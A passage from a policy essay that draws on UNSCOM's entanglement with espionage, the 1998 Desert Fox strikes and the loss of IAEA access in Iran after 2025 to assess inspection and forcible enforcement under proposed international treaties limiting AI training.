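His case is a poorer guide to the value of anonymity. Iraq opened its files because it knew exactly who had left and how much he knew. An anonymous message to UNSCOM might have told inspectors where to look, but it would not have caused the same alarm in Baghdad. A future informant might have to choose between staying hidden and provoking disclosure. An anonymous tip can still provoke disclosure if officials suspect that someone has talked but can't tell who, since each of them then has a reason to confess before the others do.

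Inspectors would also have to check what informants told them. During the interview in Amman, the IAEA's Maurizio Zifferero showed Kamel a document about the nuclear programme that had arrived by fax that April. Both men thought it was a forgery. Large rewards would encourage false reports as well as true ones. A rival government could also plant false ones to use up a country's yearly allowance of challenge inspections.

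## Keeping inspection apart from espionage

UNSCOM had no spies or satellites of its own, so it relied on governments for intelligence. Rolf Ekeus wrote in the Carnegie volume that more than 30 governments provided it, though fewer than five did so regularly. This helped inspectors find things Iraq had hidden. But the arrangement also brought foreign intelligence services into a country they badly wanted to watch, and in 1999 newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's access for its own purposes.

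### Why UNSCOM relied on national intelligence

Inspectors had to know which buildings to visit. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) traced their early successes to leads such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, and reported that the leads were running out. American U-2 flights supplied new leads. The planes' cameras could photograph one factory in detail or scan a large area for new roads, power lines and buildings. UNSCOM owned the pictures but needed American approval to share them, and had only two staff trained to interpret them. Israeli photo interpreters helped under an arrangement with Washington.

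Governments also lent UNSCOM many of its experts, and some of these came from intelligence agencies.

In return, the agencies expected to learn whether their tips were right, because otherwise they could not judge their sources. Ekeus considered this feedback essential and thought inspectors should keep each exchange secret from every other government. This was a sensible way to get better tips, but it meant that UNSCOM told a few governments some of what its teams had learned in Iraq, and the rest of the Security Council could not check how much.

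### The search for the people hiding weapons

After the farm documents of 1995, UNSCOM tried to find out who was moving and hiding the evidence. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, listed the suspects as the Special Republican Guard, the Special Security Organization and the General Intelligence Directorate. Saddam Hussein also relied on these forces to keep him alive and in power.

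Inspectors called their method "shake the tree". A surprise visit would prompt Iraqi guards to move whatever they were hiding, and UNSCOM would watch and listen while they did. *UNSCOM, the US, and Iraq's Proscribed Weapons* (Mylroie, 1998), a newsletter hostile to the Clinton administration, dates the first of these inspections to March 1996, when Iraq held teams at the gate for hours.

Thomas Lippman and Barton Gellman described UNSCOM's eavesdropping in a Washington Post article of 8 January 1999, preserved in Klevnas's mailing-list post *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. The inspector Scott Ritter proposed it on a trip to Israel in 1995, and Ekeus approved it the following year. Inspectors carried commercial radio scanners and digital recorders around Iraq, then had the tapes delivered by hand to Britain, Israel and the United States for decoding. On the tapes, Iraqi officials warned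 weapons sites that inspectors were coming and told them what to hide. UNSCOM received the decoded warnings too late to use them during those inspections, but it learned from them how the concealment worked.

The guards who hid weapons and the guards who protected Saddam used the same encrypted frequencies, so UNSCOM could hardly record one group without recording the other. Ekeus says he told Security Council members in early 1997 that tracking weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

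In March 1998 the United States took over and replaced the scanners with automatic equipment that sent the signals by satellite to the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. American officials said that carrying scanners had become too dangerous for inspectors, but Ritter said that Washington had pushed Britain and Israel out to get control of the intelligence. Only Richard Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, could now see the results. Israel had supplied complete transcripts, but the Americans supplied partial ones. UNSCOM could not tell what the Americans had left out, although officials arranged one visit to inspect the raw material.

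Mylroie, summarising other Washington Post reports, says that the United States asked Butler in January 1998 to abandon a search of the Special Security Organization's headquarters. That spring it decided to slow UNSCOM's most confrontational inspections. Washington therefore took control of the eavesdropping just as it was losing interest in the searches that had justified it.

### The reports of early 1999

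The affair became public on 6 January 1999, three weeks after the inspectors left Iraq. Gellman's *UNSCOM colluded with US*, a reprint of his Washington Post story, reported that Kofi Annan had evidence he found convincing that inspectors had helped American efforts to undermine the Iraqi government. Annan's spokesman denied the report the same day. According to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), Annan had "only rumours", and Butler had categorically denied the allegations when Annan asked him.

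*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reported that American officials first called the intelligence a by-product of the inspectors' work. Within two days they had confirmed the radio monitoring. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, they argued that UNSCOM had asked for it, that UN resolutions called on members to help, and that Iraq was to blame for using the same forces to guard its weapons and its leader.

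A more damaging report followed on 2 March. As Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises it, American technicians installed equipment in 1996 to relay pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras to Baghdad, and hid antennas inside it to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* adds Ritter's claim that nine CIA officials were on an inspection team in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996. That month, Iraq turned a team away from four military sites.

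| Allegation | Evidence by March 1999 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| UNSCOM's scanners, and later American equipment, recorded Saddam's security forces | American officials confirmed it | Washington said this served UNSCOM's mandate. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for the United States |
| The United States kept recordings that had nothing to do with weapons | American officials confirmed it | They said the material had proved of little value |
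| Technicians hid antennas in the camera equipment without telling UNSCOM | Unnamed American officials, in the Washington Post | The White House would not comment directly. Annan, Butler and Ekeus denied any knowledge |
| CIA officials on the June 1996 team may have organised the coup attempt | Ritter, who did not prove all his claims | The White House said that no intelligence gathered for UNSCOM had served regime change |

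The radio monitoring is the easier of the two operations to defend. UNSCOM started it to find weapons, and nobody could have listened to the guards without also hearing about Saddam. But the defence grew weaker in 1998, when one government with a policy of overthrowing Saddam began deciding alone what was relevant. If the report was accurate, the hidden antennas had no such justification. Ekeus seems to have accepted that something of the kind took place. In 2002 he wrote of "clumsy efforts" by supporting governments to use the listening system for "extracurricular" ends, which harmed UNSCOM's credibility and gained those responsible nothing of value.

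### The damage to UNSCOM

Crossette (1999) reported in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections* that diplomats at the UN soon doubted that the inspections or Butler's career there would survive. On 4 February Butler announced that he would not seek another term. Joseph Cirincione later wrote in the Carnegie volume that the reported espionage deprived UNSCOM of the Council's support and brought about its end.

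That probably overstates the newspapers' influence. Iraq had already stopped cooperating, the inspectors had already left, and Russia, France and China already wanted to lift sanctions. The reports did discredit the inspectors' defence of their own conduct. When Iraq expelled the American staff in 1997, most governments had treated the charge of spying as a pretext. The charge now looked at least partly true, and it looked more serious after reports that intercepts had helped to pick targets for the December air strikes.

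In March 1999 a UN panel on Iraqi disarmament recommended that inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, instead of experts on loan, and that monitoring serve only the Security Council's resolutions. Fourteen of the panel's twenty members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so the inspectors themselves were close to admitting that the old arrangement had failed.

### Was Iraq hiding weapons or protecting its leader?

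After American forces found no stockpiles in 2003, Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the late 1990s needed another explanation. Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist, argued in 2018 that Iraq had been protecting Saddam's security forces from the inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) sets out his evidence and builds on it.

Iraq had good reason to fear that inspections would help Saddam's enemies reach him. The United States was supporting his opponents, and he had faced uprisings, coup plots and assassination attempts. The Special Security Organization both hid weapons programmes and protected Saddam, so inspectors who questioned its officers would learn how to reach him. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to palaces or sites connected with that organisation. In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors'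 latest request would endanger the government. Koblentz found no evidence for the usual explanation of Iraq's obstruction, that it wanted Iran to think it might still have weapons.

The recordings are the strongest part of this case, because the speakers had little reason to mislead one another. The pattern of blocked visits is weaker evidence, because if the same officers guarded both the weapons secrets and the president, Iraq would have blocked the same buildings to protect either one.

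The theory also does not explain a good deal of Iraq's behaviour. Iraq hid its biological programme from 1991 to 1995, before UNSCOM began pursuing the security services. Later it refused to let inspectors take missile engine parts abroad and seized a document about bombs dropped in the 1980s, though neither the parts nor the document would have helped an assassin. Coe and Vaynman accept that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, but they conclude that without the threat to Saddam's security, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive inspections, and there would have been no war. This goes too far, because a government that intends to rearm has other reasons to keep inspectors away from its records and engineers.

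Koblentz explains well how the United States misread Iraq's refusals to admit inspectors. Most senior American officials took each blocked visit as a sign of hidden weapons, though a few intelligence analysts suggested that Iraq might also fear for the regime's safety.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman turn this problem into a general theory. In their model, one state might secretly arm and another state watches it. Suppose that in each period arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *p*. Success is obvious at once, and the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded with probability *τ*. An agreement saves both sides the cost of arming or fighting. Call that saving *S*, the most that the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance, and let *G* be what new weapons would gain the cheater compared with being punished. If we ignore the lower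 value of future payoffs, an agreement can deter cheating when:

*S* × [*p* + *τ*(1 − *p*)] ≥ *p* × *G* − *k*

The faster a state can arm, the larger the share of unfinished attempts the watcher must detect. With invented values of 10 for *S*, 50 for *G* and 1 for *k*, the watcher must detect at least a third of them if arming succeeds one time in ten, and at least 88 per cent if it succeeds one time in five.

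Inspectors looking for cheating also learn things that would help in a war. If they didn't, the inspected state could admit as many inspectors as it took to make cheating visible, and in the model an agreement would always be possible. But beyond some level of access, the watching state does better by attacking with what it has learned than by keeping the agreement, so the inspected state will not allow more. No agreement is possible when making cheating visible requires more access than the inspected state can safely grant.

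Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. Britain resisted inspections on land partly because they would have exposed how small its stocks were. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles avoided this problem by narrowing the inspections. American negotiators had first proposed visits anywhere at any time, then realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Under the final treaty, inspectors watched the gate of one missile factory in each country. A sensor showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

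### What an inspector could learn in a data centre

In Coe and Vaynman's account, the trade-off is severe when the forbidden activity looks much like permitted activity, so that inspectors must look closely, and the places they must inspect contain other secrets. Both conditions hold for AI. Large data centres may hold companies' model weights, unpublished training methods and customer data, and some also run work for armed forces or intelligence agencies.

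Model weights pose a special difficulty because an inspector who copied them would have the model, whereas an American inspecting a Soviet missile factory could not take a missile home. A dishonest inspector could therefore spread the technology that the agreement is meant to contain.

Inspectors would also learn things that could help a rival plan an attack. The two MIRI drafts allow attacks on forbidden clusters so that cheaters will feel vulnerable. But a compliant government would be just as vulnerable, and it would be giving rivals the location, layout and power supply of sites that its economy might depend on. The danger is greatest for states without nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

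The history of naval treaties suggests that the trade-off is milder for very large sites. A hundred thousand H100s in standard servers draw about 125 megawatts before cooling, and satellites can see the substations and the heat. Governments could police a limit on data centres of that size with few visits, much as they once counted battleships. Sixteen H100s draw only about 20 kilowatts and could sit in the back of an office, so the lower the drafters set the threshold, the more enforcement would depend on inspectors going inside.

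### What safeguards could do

The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets a government reject individual inspectors. This would exclude known intelligence officers, but it would have done little about the technicians who reportedly bugged UNSCOM's cameras, because they had real work to do there. A government could also use its right of refusal to keep out the most capable inspectors. Scher and colleagues would have American and Chinese inspectors work side by side on the runs that need supervision. An advantage is that each government would know whom the other's inspectors worked for and could guard its secrets accordingly. In a third country, each team could also watch the other.

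Limiting what inspectors report would reduce what a spy could learn. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third-party monitor that reveals only whether a state is complying, though they note that a rival might penetrate it, as the United States reportedly did with UNSCOM. But Hatt, the former UNSCOM commissioner, argues that inspectors must be able to explain to political leaders how they reached a judgement, especially when asking for controversial action. No government would bomb a data centre, or accept that someone else had, because an agency reported a violation without explaining it.

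Confidentiality rules are meant to protect the details that inspectors do see. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off its computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show by other means that it is complying. Chemical inspectors can work without access to the computers, but AI inspectors could not, because the computation is what they have come to check. Hatt adds that analysts will keep informal ties with the agencies they came from regardless of the rules, and recommends that the inspectorate pay the analysts itself so that they know whom they work for.

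The most attractive idea is a device that reports only one fact, as the missile sensor did. This could be Scher's proposed software, which would report only violations, or a meter that records only when chips are busy. Even if such devices worked, two problems would remain. An automatic classifier would sometimes mistake legal work for training, and the agreements Coe and Vaynman describe become harder to sustain as false alarms grow more common. A plain record of activity would also reveal some information. If a defence ministry's chips suddenly ran at full power for a week, a rival might guess that an operation was coming.

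The United States reportedly hid antennas in the relay equipment for UNSCOM's cameras, which Iraq had agreed to accept. A data-centre monitor could conceal spying equipment in the same way, so neither side should supply it alone. The two sides could design it together and build many copies, and each side would then pick some at random to take apart before the rest went into use.

None of this would end ordinary spying, and the draft treaty is not meant to. Its list of acceptable "national technical means", the diplomatic term for a state's own surveillance, includes signals interception and cyber capabilities as well as satellites, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Governments would collect intelligence anyway, and the agency would need some of it. But if hacking a data centre can count as verification, its owner will find it hard to tell whether an intruder is a treaty partner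 checking compliance or a thief.

### Who would do the inspecting

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University held a research sprint on arms control and AI, where two teams studied who carries out inspections under past treaties. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examines 99 verification arrangements in treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the states inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. In treaties with more members, an international body carried out the inspections in 47 per cent of arrangements.

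Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) used the same data in *Who Watches?* and found that international bodies conducted nine of the thirteen challenge inspections, although they ran only 21 per cent of all arrangements. They infer that a neutral institution matters most when relations are hostile, though an international body is not necessarily neutral, as UNSCOM showed. The sample of thirteen is also small, and the data record what treaties provided for, not whether it worked.

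The two teams disagree about what to build first. Chennery and colleagues would begin with two-party agreements under which governments oversee AI laboratories, and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new agency modelled on the one that enforces the chemical weapons ban. It would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of electricity, chip exports and cloud services. An anomaly would trigger an inspection automatically, so no state would have to reveal its intelligence or risk offending a powerful country to get inspectors sent.

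Such an agency would struggle to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons agency at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The chemical weapons agency also makes most staff leave after seven years, so it already loses experienced people.

An agency that cannot afford experts will be tempted to borrow them, most likely from the American and Chinese governments and the AI companies. UNSCOM borrowed staff for much the same reason. Inspectors who expect to work for an AI company afterwards pose a related risk, since they will arrive knowing its competitors' methods. The agency could bar them from the industry for some years after they leave, but it would then have to pay them even more. Paying a thousand inspectors $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year,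 which is a lot for an international agency but far less than the AI industry spends on chips.

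## Answering refusal with force

In August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with disarmament inspections. The United States and Britain threatened to bomb it, recalled their bombers when it backed down in November, and attacked in December.

### August to December 1998

On 3 August UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, met Tariq Aziz in Baghdad. Aziz insisted that Iraq had no forbidden weapons left and wanted Butler to tell the Security Council so. Butler said he could not do that without evidence. Two days later Iraq suspended disarmament inspections by both UNSCOM and the IAEA, but let monitors keep visiting sites already under surveillance.

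On 9 September the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1194, which condemned the suspension and halted the Council's regular reviews of sanctions until Iraq backed down. The Council also offered a comprehensive review of Iraq's compliance if cooperation resumed. Iraq wanted a promise that the review would lead to the end of the oil embargo. The Council would not give one, and on 31 October Iraq stopped UNSCOM's monitoring as well. On 5 November, in Resolution 1205, the Council unanimously called this a "flagrant violation" of the ceasefire terms. The Council did not threaten force in either resolution, but the United States and Britain held that they already had the authority to use it.

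UNSCOM pulled its staff out on 11 November. Three days later, American bombers were on their way when Kofi Annan received a letter from Aziz promising to resume cooperation. President Bill Clinton recalled the aircraft. An annex to the letter looked like a list of conditions, so American officials spent another day getting assurances that it was not. Clinton and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, then said that they would attack without further warning if Iraq broke this promise.

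Inspections restarted on 18 November, and Butler reported on 15 December. He wrote that Iraq had cooperated with most visits to monitored sites. But it had handed over hardly any of the documents he had requested, blocked a team at an office of the ruling Baath Party, and interfered with photography and interviews. At one site, inspectors found that Iraq had emptied the building before they arrived. Butler concluded that UNSCOM could not carry out its disarmament work. The IAEA reported the same week that Iraq had cooperated well enough for IAEA inspectors to do their work.

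Iraq was not bombed in 1997, when it obstructed inspectors more seriously than in December 1998. The 1998 offences led to an attack mainly because Clinton and Blair had committed themselves in November to attack if Iraq obstructed inspectors again. They had already recalled the bombers once, and ignoring Butler's report would have made another threat hard to believe.

Butler withdrew his staff overnight after an American diplomat advised him to think of their safety. He did not consult the Security Council, which was discussing his report when the first missiles struck. Clinton said even a few days' delay would have let Iraq disperse its forces, and that he did not want to start a campaign during Ramadan, which was about to begin. Many critics doubted his explanation for the timing because the House of Representatives was about to vote on his impeachment.

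### What Desert Fox hit

Operation Desert Fox lasted about 70 hours, from the night of 16 December to 19 December. American and British forces fired some 415 cruise missiles and dropped about 600 bombs on roughly 100 targets. William Arkin, a defence analyst, sorted the target list in the Washington Post a month later.

| Type of target | Number |
|---|---|
| Palaces, secret police, guard units and other supports of the government | 49 |
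| Air defences | 35 |
| Sites linked to chemical or biological weapons or missiles | 13 |
| Republican Guard bases in the south | 3 |

The Pentagon counted some of the security units as weapons targets because it suspected them of helping to hide weapons. Even so, most of the targets were not places where Iraq could have made a weapon. American planners also avoided plants where bombing might release poisons over nearby towns. The attack therefore did little damage to the chemical and biological programmes, which worried UNSCOM most.

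Anthony Zinni, the American general in command, estimated in January 1999 that the strikes had delayed Iraq's missile programme by one to two years. Iraq declared that UNSCOM would not return. From 2000 it allowed the IAEA to check its sealed uranium once a year under its ordinary safeguards agreement, but those visits were no substitute for UNSCOM's monitoring or the IAEA's wider searches.

### Did the strikes do more harm than good?

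By Zinni's figures, the attack delayed Iraq's missile work by at most two years, but Iraq then went nearly four years without inspectors. It partly caught up in that time, and by 2002 it was producing a missile that exceeded the 150 km limit. UNSCOM's cameras and resident teams had been monitoring this kind of work, and they had cost far less than 415 cruise missiles.

Defenders of the strikes can reply that UNSCOM was already of little use. Iraq had barred new disarmament inspections in August and all UNSCOM's work in October, and it had broken its November promise within weeks. Inspectors who stayed on those terms might have given other governments false confidence. The strikes also hit the security forces Saddam depended on, which may have discouraged him from rebuilding forbidden weapons. Nobody can separate any such effect from that of sanctions and the previous seven years of inspections.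 The strikes cannot explain why American forces found no stockpiles in 2003, since Iraq had destroyed most of them in 1991.

I find the defenders' reply only partly convincing, because Butler's own report showed that routine monitoring still worked in December. Iraq was mostly letting inspectors monitor its factories, though it refused to settle questions about its past programmes. The United States and Britain could have kept the monitors in place and used sanctions to punish that refusal. Iraq might have expelled the monitors anyway, but the attack made their departure certain, and neither government had a plan for getting them back.

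### A force on Iraq's borders

By 2002 the choice in Washington seemed to be between leaving Iraq uninspected and invading it. That August, the Carnegie Endowment's *Iraq A New Approach* (2002) proposed a third option. Jessica Mathews argued that sanctions, negotiations and occasional air strikes would not restore effective inspection. She proposed "comply or else" inspections, which would depend on what she called an Inspections Implementation Force. If Iraq's government refused to comply, it would be overthrown.

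Charles Boyd, a retired American air force general, designed the force. He offered these figures only as a guide to its size:

| Element | Location or task |
|---|---|
| An armoured cavalry regiment | Jordan's border with Iraq |
| One or two air-mobile brigades | Eastern Turkey |
| Two or more brigades, with supplies and headquarters for a much larger army | Northern Saudi Arabia and Kuwait |
| Two to three times the aircraft then patrolling the no-fly zones | Closing up to two-thirds of Iraq to military movement for as long as 24 hours |
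| Riot-control units | Dispersing crowds sent to block inspectors |

The inspectors' civilian chief would choose the sites and decide whether troops went along. Most visits might need none, and Boyd thought soldiers could get in the way of some, such as interviews. For a site that Iraq valued highly, the chief could ask for an overwhelming escort, or pull the inspectors back and have aircraft destroy it. The military commander would decide how many troops to send. Before an escorted visit, the commander would tell Iraq where its forces had to stay still, and any unit that moved would be open to attack. The Security Council could dismiss the chief but could not interfere with daily work. Boyd expected the disarmament phase to take less than two years, though he opposed a deadline, and he wanted Iraq to pay.

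In return, the United States would promise not to attack Iraq as long as inspections were working. It could still say it wanted a different government in Baghdad, as it had said about Cuba for decades, but it could not act on that while Iraq complied. Mathews considered this promise critical. If Iraq expected an invasion whatever it did, it would have no reason to give up weapons it might need to resist one.

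The design of the force made that promise hard to believe. Boyd wanted it to be small and international enough not to look like an army seeking an excuse to invade, but also able to become an invasion army quickly, with equipment already in place and no essential task left to allies who might drop out. Most of the troops and probably the commander would have been American. Iraqi generals across the border would have noticed the preparations for an invasion more than the force's small size and international membership.

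Mathews acknowledged that many countries would doubt that Washington wanted inspections to succeed, and that people in the region would resent a force that disarmed Iraq and ignored Israel's weapons. That same month, Vice-President Dick Cheney argued that a return of inspectors would offer false comfort. When the United States drafted what became Resolution 1441, it first proposed armed escorts for inspectors. Other Security Council members objected, and the final text left out the escorts but let inspectors freeze movement around a site.

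Nobody ever tried the full Carnegie plan. It would have dealt well with some of the obstruction of December 1998, since a brigade could have quickly forced its way into the Baath Party office. But Butler complained most about missing documents, and soldiers can't make an official produce a file or answer a question truthfully. Boyd's remedy was the threat of invasion, which seems far out of proportion to missing files. If Iraq had kept evading inspectors in small ways, Washington would have had to choose between going to war and backing down from its threat, much as it had to in 1998.

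### Iran before the bombing

Iran is a more recent test of what happens when governments bomb facilities that inspectors are monitoring. It had signed an ordinary safeguards agreement with the IAEA and had not lost a war, so its inspections began by consent. By 2025, though, it was under threat of attack.

The dispute concerned uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need about 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons about 90 per cent. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kg in June 2025. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of this and estimated the rest from operating records. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

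Inspectors thus knew the size of the most dangerous stockpile to within a few kilograms, but they knew much less about other parts of Iran's nuclear programme. In February 2021 Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA access beyond declared nuclear sites. Since then inspectors had not seen the workshops where Iran made centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. On 12 June 2025 the agency's governing board found that Iran had breached its obligations over undeclared material and activities. Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day and agreed to an immediate inspection.

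The IAEA had planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day. The United States joined on 22 June and struck three nuclear facilities. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency stopped its work for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and had decided to withdraw every inspector by the end of the month. Iran's law suspending cooperation followed on 2 July. As in Iraq, inspectors left because of the bombing, and the government only later kept them from returning.

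An episode that spring had already shown how inspection and targeting can be confused. After visiting the underground plant at Fordow on 14 May, two IAEA inspectors took away some pages that described parts of its interior, and the agency returned them twelve days later. The IAEA called their removal an oversight and said the pages held nothing that compromised security. The United States bombed Fordow and other plants the following month. In August Iran withdrew its acceptance of both inspectors, which the agency considered unjustified.

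### A partial recovery and a second war

Inspectors returned to the Bushehr nuclear power station at the end of August 2025. On 9 September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspecting all declared sites. The agreement lasted until 20 November, when the board demanded fuller information and Iran declared it void. Some access continued after that. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, records visits to every undamaged facility except a power station in the early stages of construction. AP overlooked these visits when it later stated that inspectors had seen only Bushehr since the first strikes.

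Iran still would not let inspectors into any of the damaged sites. It told the agency on 2 February that attacks and continuing threats made normal safeguards legally untenable and physically impracticable. Grossi answered the next day that Iran could not make its obligations conditional on an end to threats. Satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to look inside, and Iran refused.

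Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February. Technical discussions were due to start in Vienna the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and striking military commands, airfields and some nuclear sites. The IAEA stopped its inspections for a second time.

Most of the following table comes from three IAEA reports. The last row comes from *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), which reports what Grossi told the agency's board in November.

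| Date | Access to facilities the 2025 strikes did not damage | Access to facilities they damaged | Uranium enriched to 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 13 June 2025 | Regular inspections | Regular inspections, including Fordow in May | 440.9 kg, nearly all verified |
| 3 September 2025 | Bushehr only | None | Verification overdue |
| 27 February 2026 | All but one visited at least once | None | Whereabouts unverified |
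| 4 June 2026 | Bushehr only since the new attacks | None | Amount and whereabouts unverified |
| 19 November 2026 | Bushehr only in the past quarter | None | Unaccounted for |

Inspectors need access to Bushehr less than to any other site, because it runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent. FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, says the visits there have continued because Russia insisted on them. Iraq likewise let the IAEA check its sealed uranium after 1998 but kept the agency away from everything else.

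### Where access to Iran stands now

The United States and Iran continued both to fight and to negotiate through 2026. AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026) describes a second round of American air strikes on 11 June, after talks had stalled, and retaliatory Iranian strikes aimed at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan. Within a week the two sides had an interim agreement. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports that under the agreement Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them.

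Grossi said that the deal gave inspectors access, but Iran's deputy foreign minister had just said there were no plans to admit any, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026). In September, France, Germany, Britain and the United States brought another resolution to the IAEA's board. They introduced it in a joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026).

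By mid-November inspectors still had not entered any nuclear site hit in the 2025 strikes. They did not know exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss resuming inspections while President Trump was threatening more attacks. AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) adds that Iran objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and wanted the agency to protect what it learned.

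The four Western governments accused Iran of stonewalling and said that no technical obstacle blocked the inspectors. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state outlet PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Both sides are partly right. The bombing interrupted the inspections, but Iran has had many months to report on its uranium and could have done so without letting anyone into a damaged building.

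According to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026), Trump called renewed attacks "highly unlikely" if the talks made progress. By December he was less hopeful, judging by the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

The strikes on Iran did much more physical damage than Desert Fox. They destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, so Iran can't quickly turn a large amount of uranium into weapons material at those sites. But the outside world also lost track of a uranium stockpile that inspectors had been checking regularly. Whether the strikes were worth that loss depends on whether Iran has a small hidden plant that could finish the enrichment. Inspectors are best placed to find out, but they have no access.

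The months between the two wars are the most useful part of the record for anyone planning to enforce a treaty this way, because inspections resumed after the bombing. Inspectors negotiated their way back into most of the undamaged sites in about six months, but the second attack ended that access. Nobody knows whether they would have reached the damaged sites too. Iran had made no concessions on those, and it may have been opening harmless buildings to buy time.

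### The article on Protective Actions

The annotated treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would make attacks of this kind a recognised way to enforce it. Article XII lets a member take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to. The target may be a member, a non-member or a private group.

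The trigger for force is broad because the treaty's definitions count any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. If a company conducted an illegal training run of 10^24 FLOP, an attacker would have to show only the breach, not that the company aimed to build superintelligence. Members may also act against preparations, so evidence of an undeclared cluster of chips could justify an attack before any training began.

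Except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations", the attacker must try other measures first. The article suggests trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. Force must be a last resort, necessary and proportionate. The attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical, subject to the needs of the mission. It may not use the operation to change a government, take territory or resources, or pursue wider military aims.

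The attacker also has to publish a statement, at the start or as soon as security permits. The statement must explain the attack's purpose, identify the activities and equipment it targets, and promise to stop once the other side meets stated conditions. The operation must end when the treaty's inspection agency certifies that the forbidden work has ceased, when the other side verifiably gives up or destroys its chips, or when the attacker decides the threat has passed.

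Other members promise not to treat a "measured" Protective Action as aggression or answer it with reprisals or sanctions. The agency's council reviews every attack afterwards. If the council finds an attack unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can use the same remedies as for any other breach, including calls for sanctions and orders to give up AI hardware.

### Which failures the limits address

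The ban on changing governments addresses the clearest fault in both precedents. Nearly half the Desert Fox targets helped keep Saddam in power, and the attack of February 2026 killed Iran's head of state. Neither campaign would easily comply with the article. An attacker that had to name its targets and its conditions for stopping would find it harder to widen a strike on data centres into a war against a government. It could still bomb air defences or command posts by arguing that this was necessary to reach the chips, and it would be the first to judge whether that was true.

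Article XII would also have improved on Desert Fox by requiring the attacker to say at the start what the target could do to end the attack. Desert Fox ended after 70 hours without any Iraqi concession, and the inspectors were still out of Iraq.

But the certificate that ends an attack depends on inspectors, and in both Iraq and Iran the attack led to their departure. Article XII has no provision for evacuating inspectors, protecting their records and cameras, or getting them back in. If the target expelled them, as it probably would, the agency could not certify that forbidden work had stopped, and the target could not easily prove that it had surrendered its chips. The attacker would have to decide for itself when the threat was over, using its own satellites and spies.

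A better article would settle, before the first strike, how inspectors would return. It could require the attacker to offer a pause as soon as the target readmitted them, and to spare any site where they were still working or that they had already cleared. After June 2025, inspectors regained access only to Iran's undamaged sites, which suggests that sparing part of a programme helps preserve some inspection.

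The duty to try peaceful measures first would help least when governments were most frightened. In December 1998 Clinton attacked Iraq while the Security Council was still discussing Butler's report, and in February 2026 the second war began two days after a round of talks. Both attackers could have called the situation time-sensitive. With AI the claim would often be true, because a large hidden cluster might finish a forbidden training run within days. The drafters hope their dispute procedure is fast enough for members to wait for a ruling, but they admit that no treaty can stop a state from taking action it thinks its security requires.

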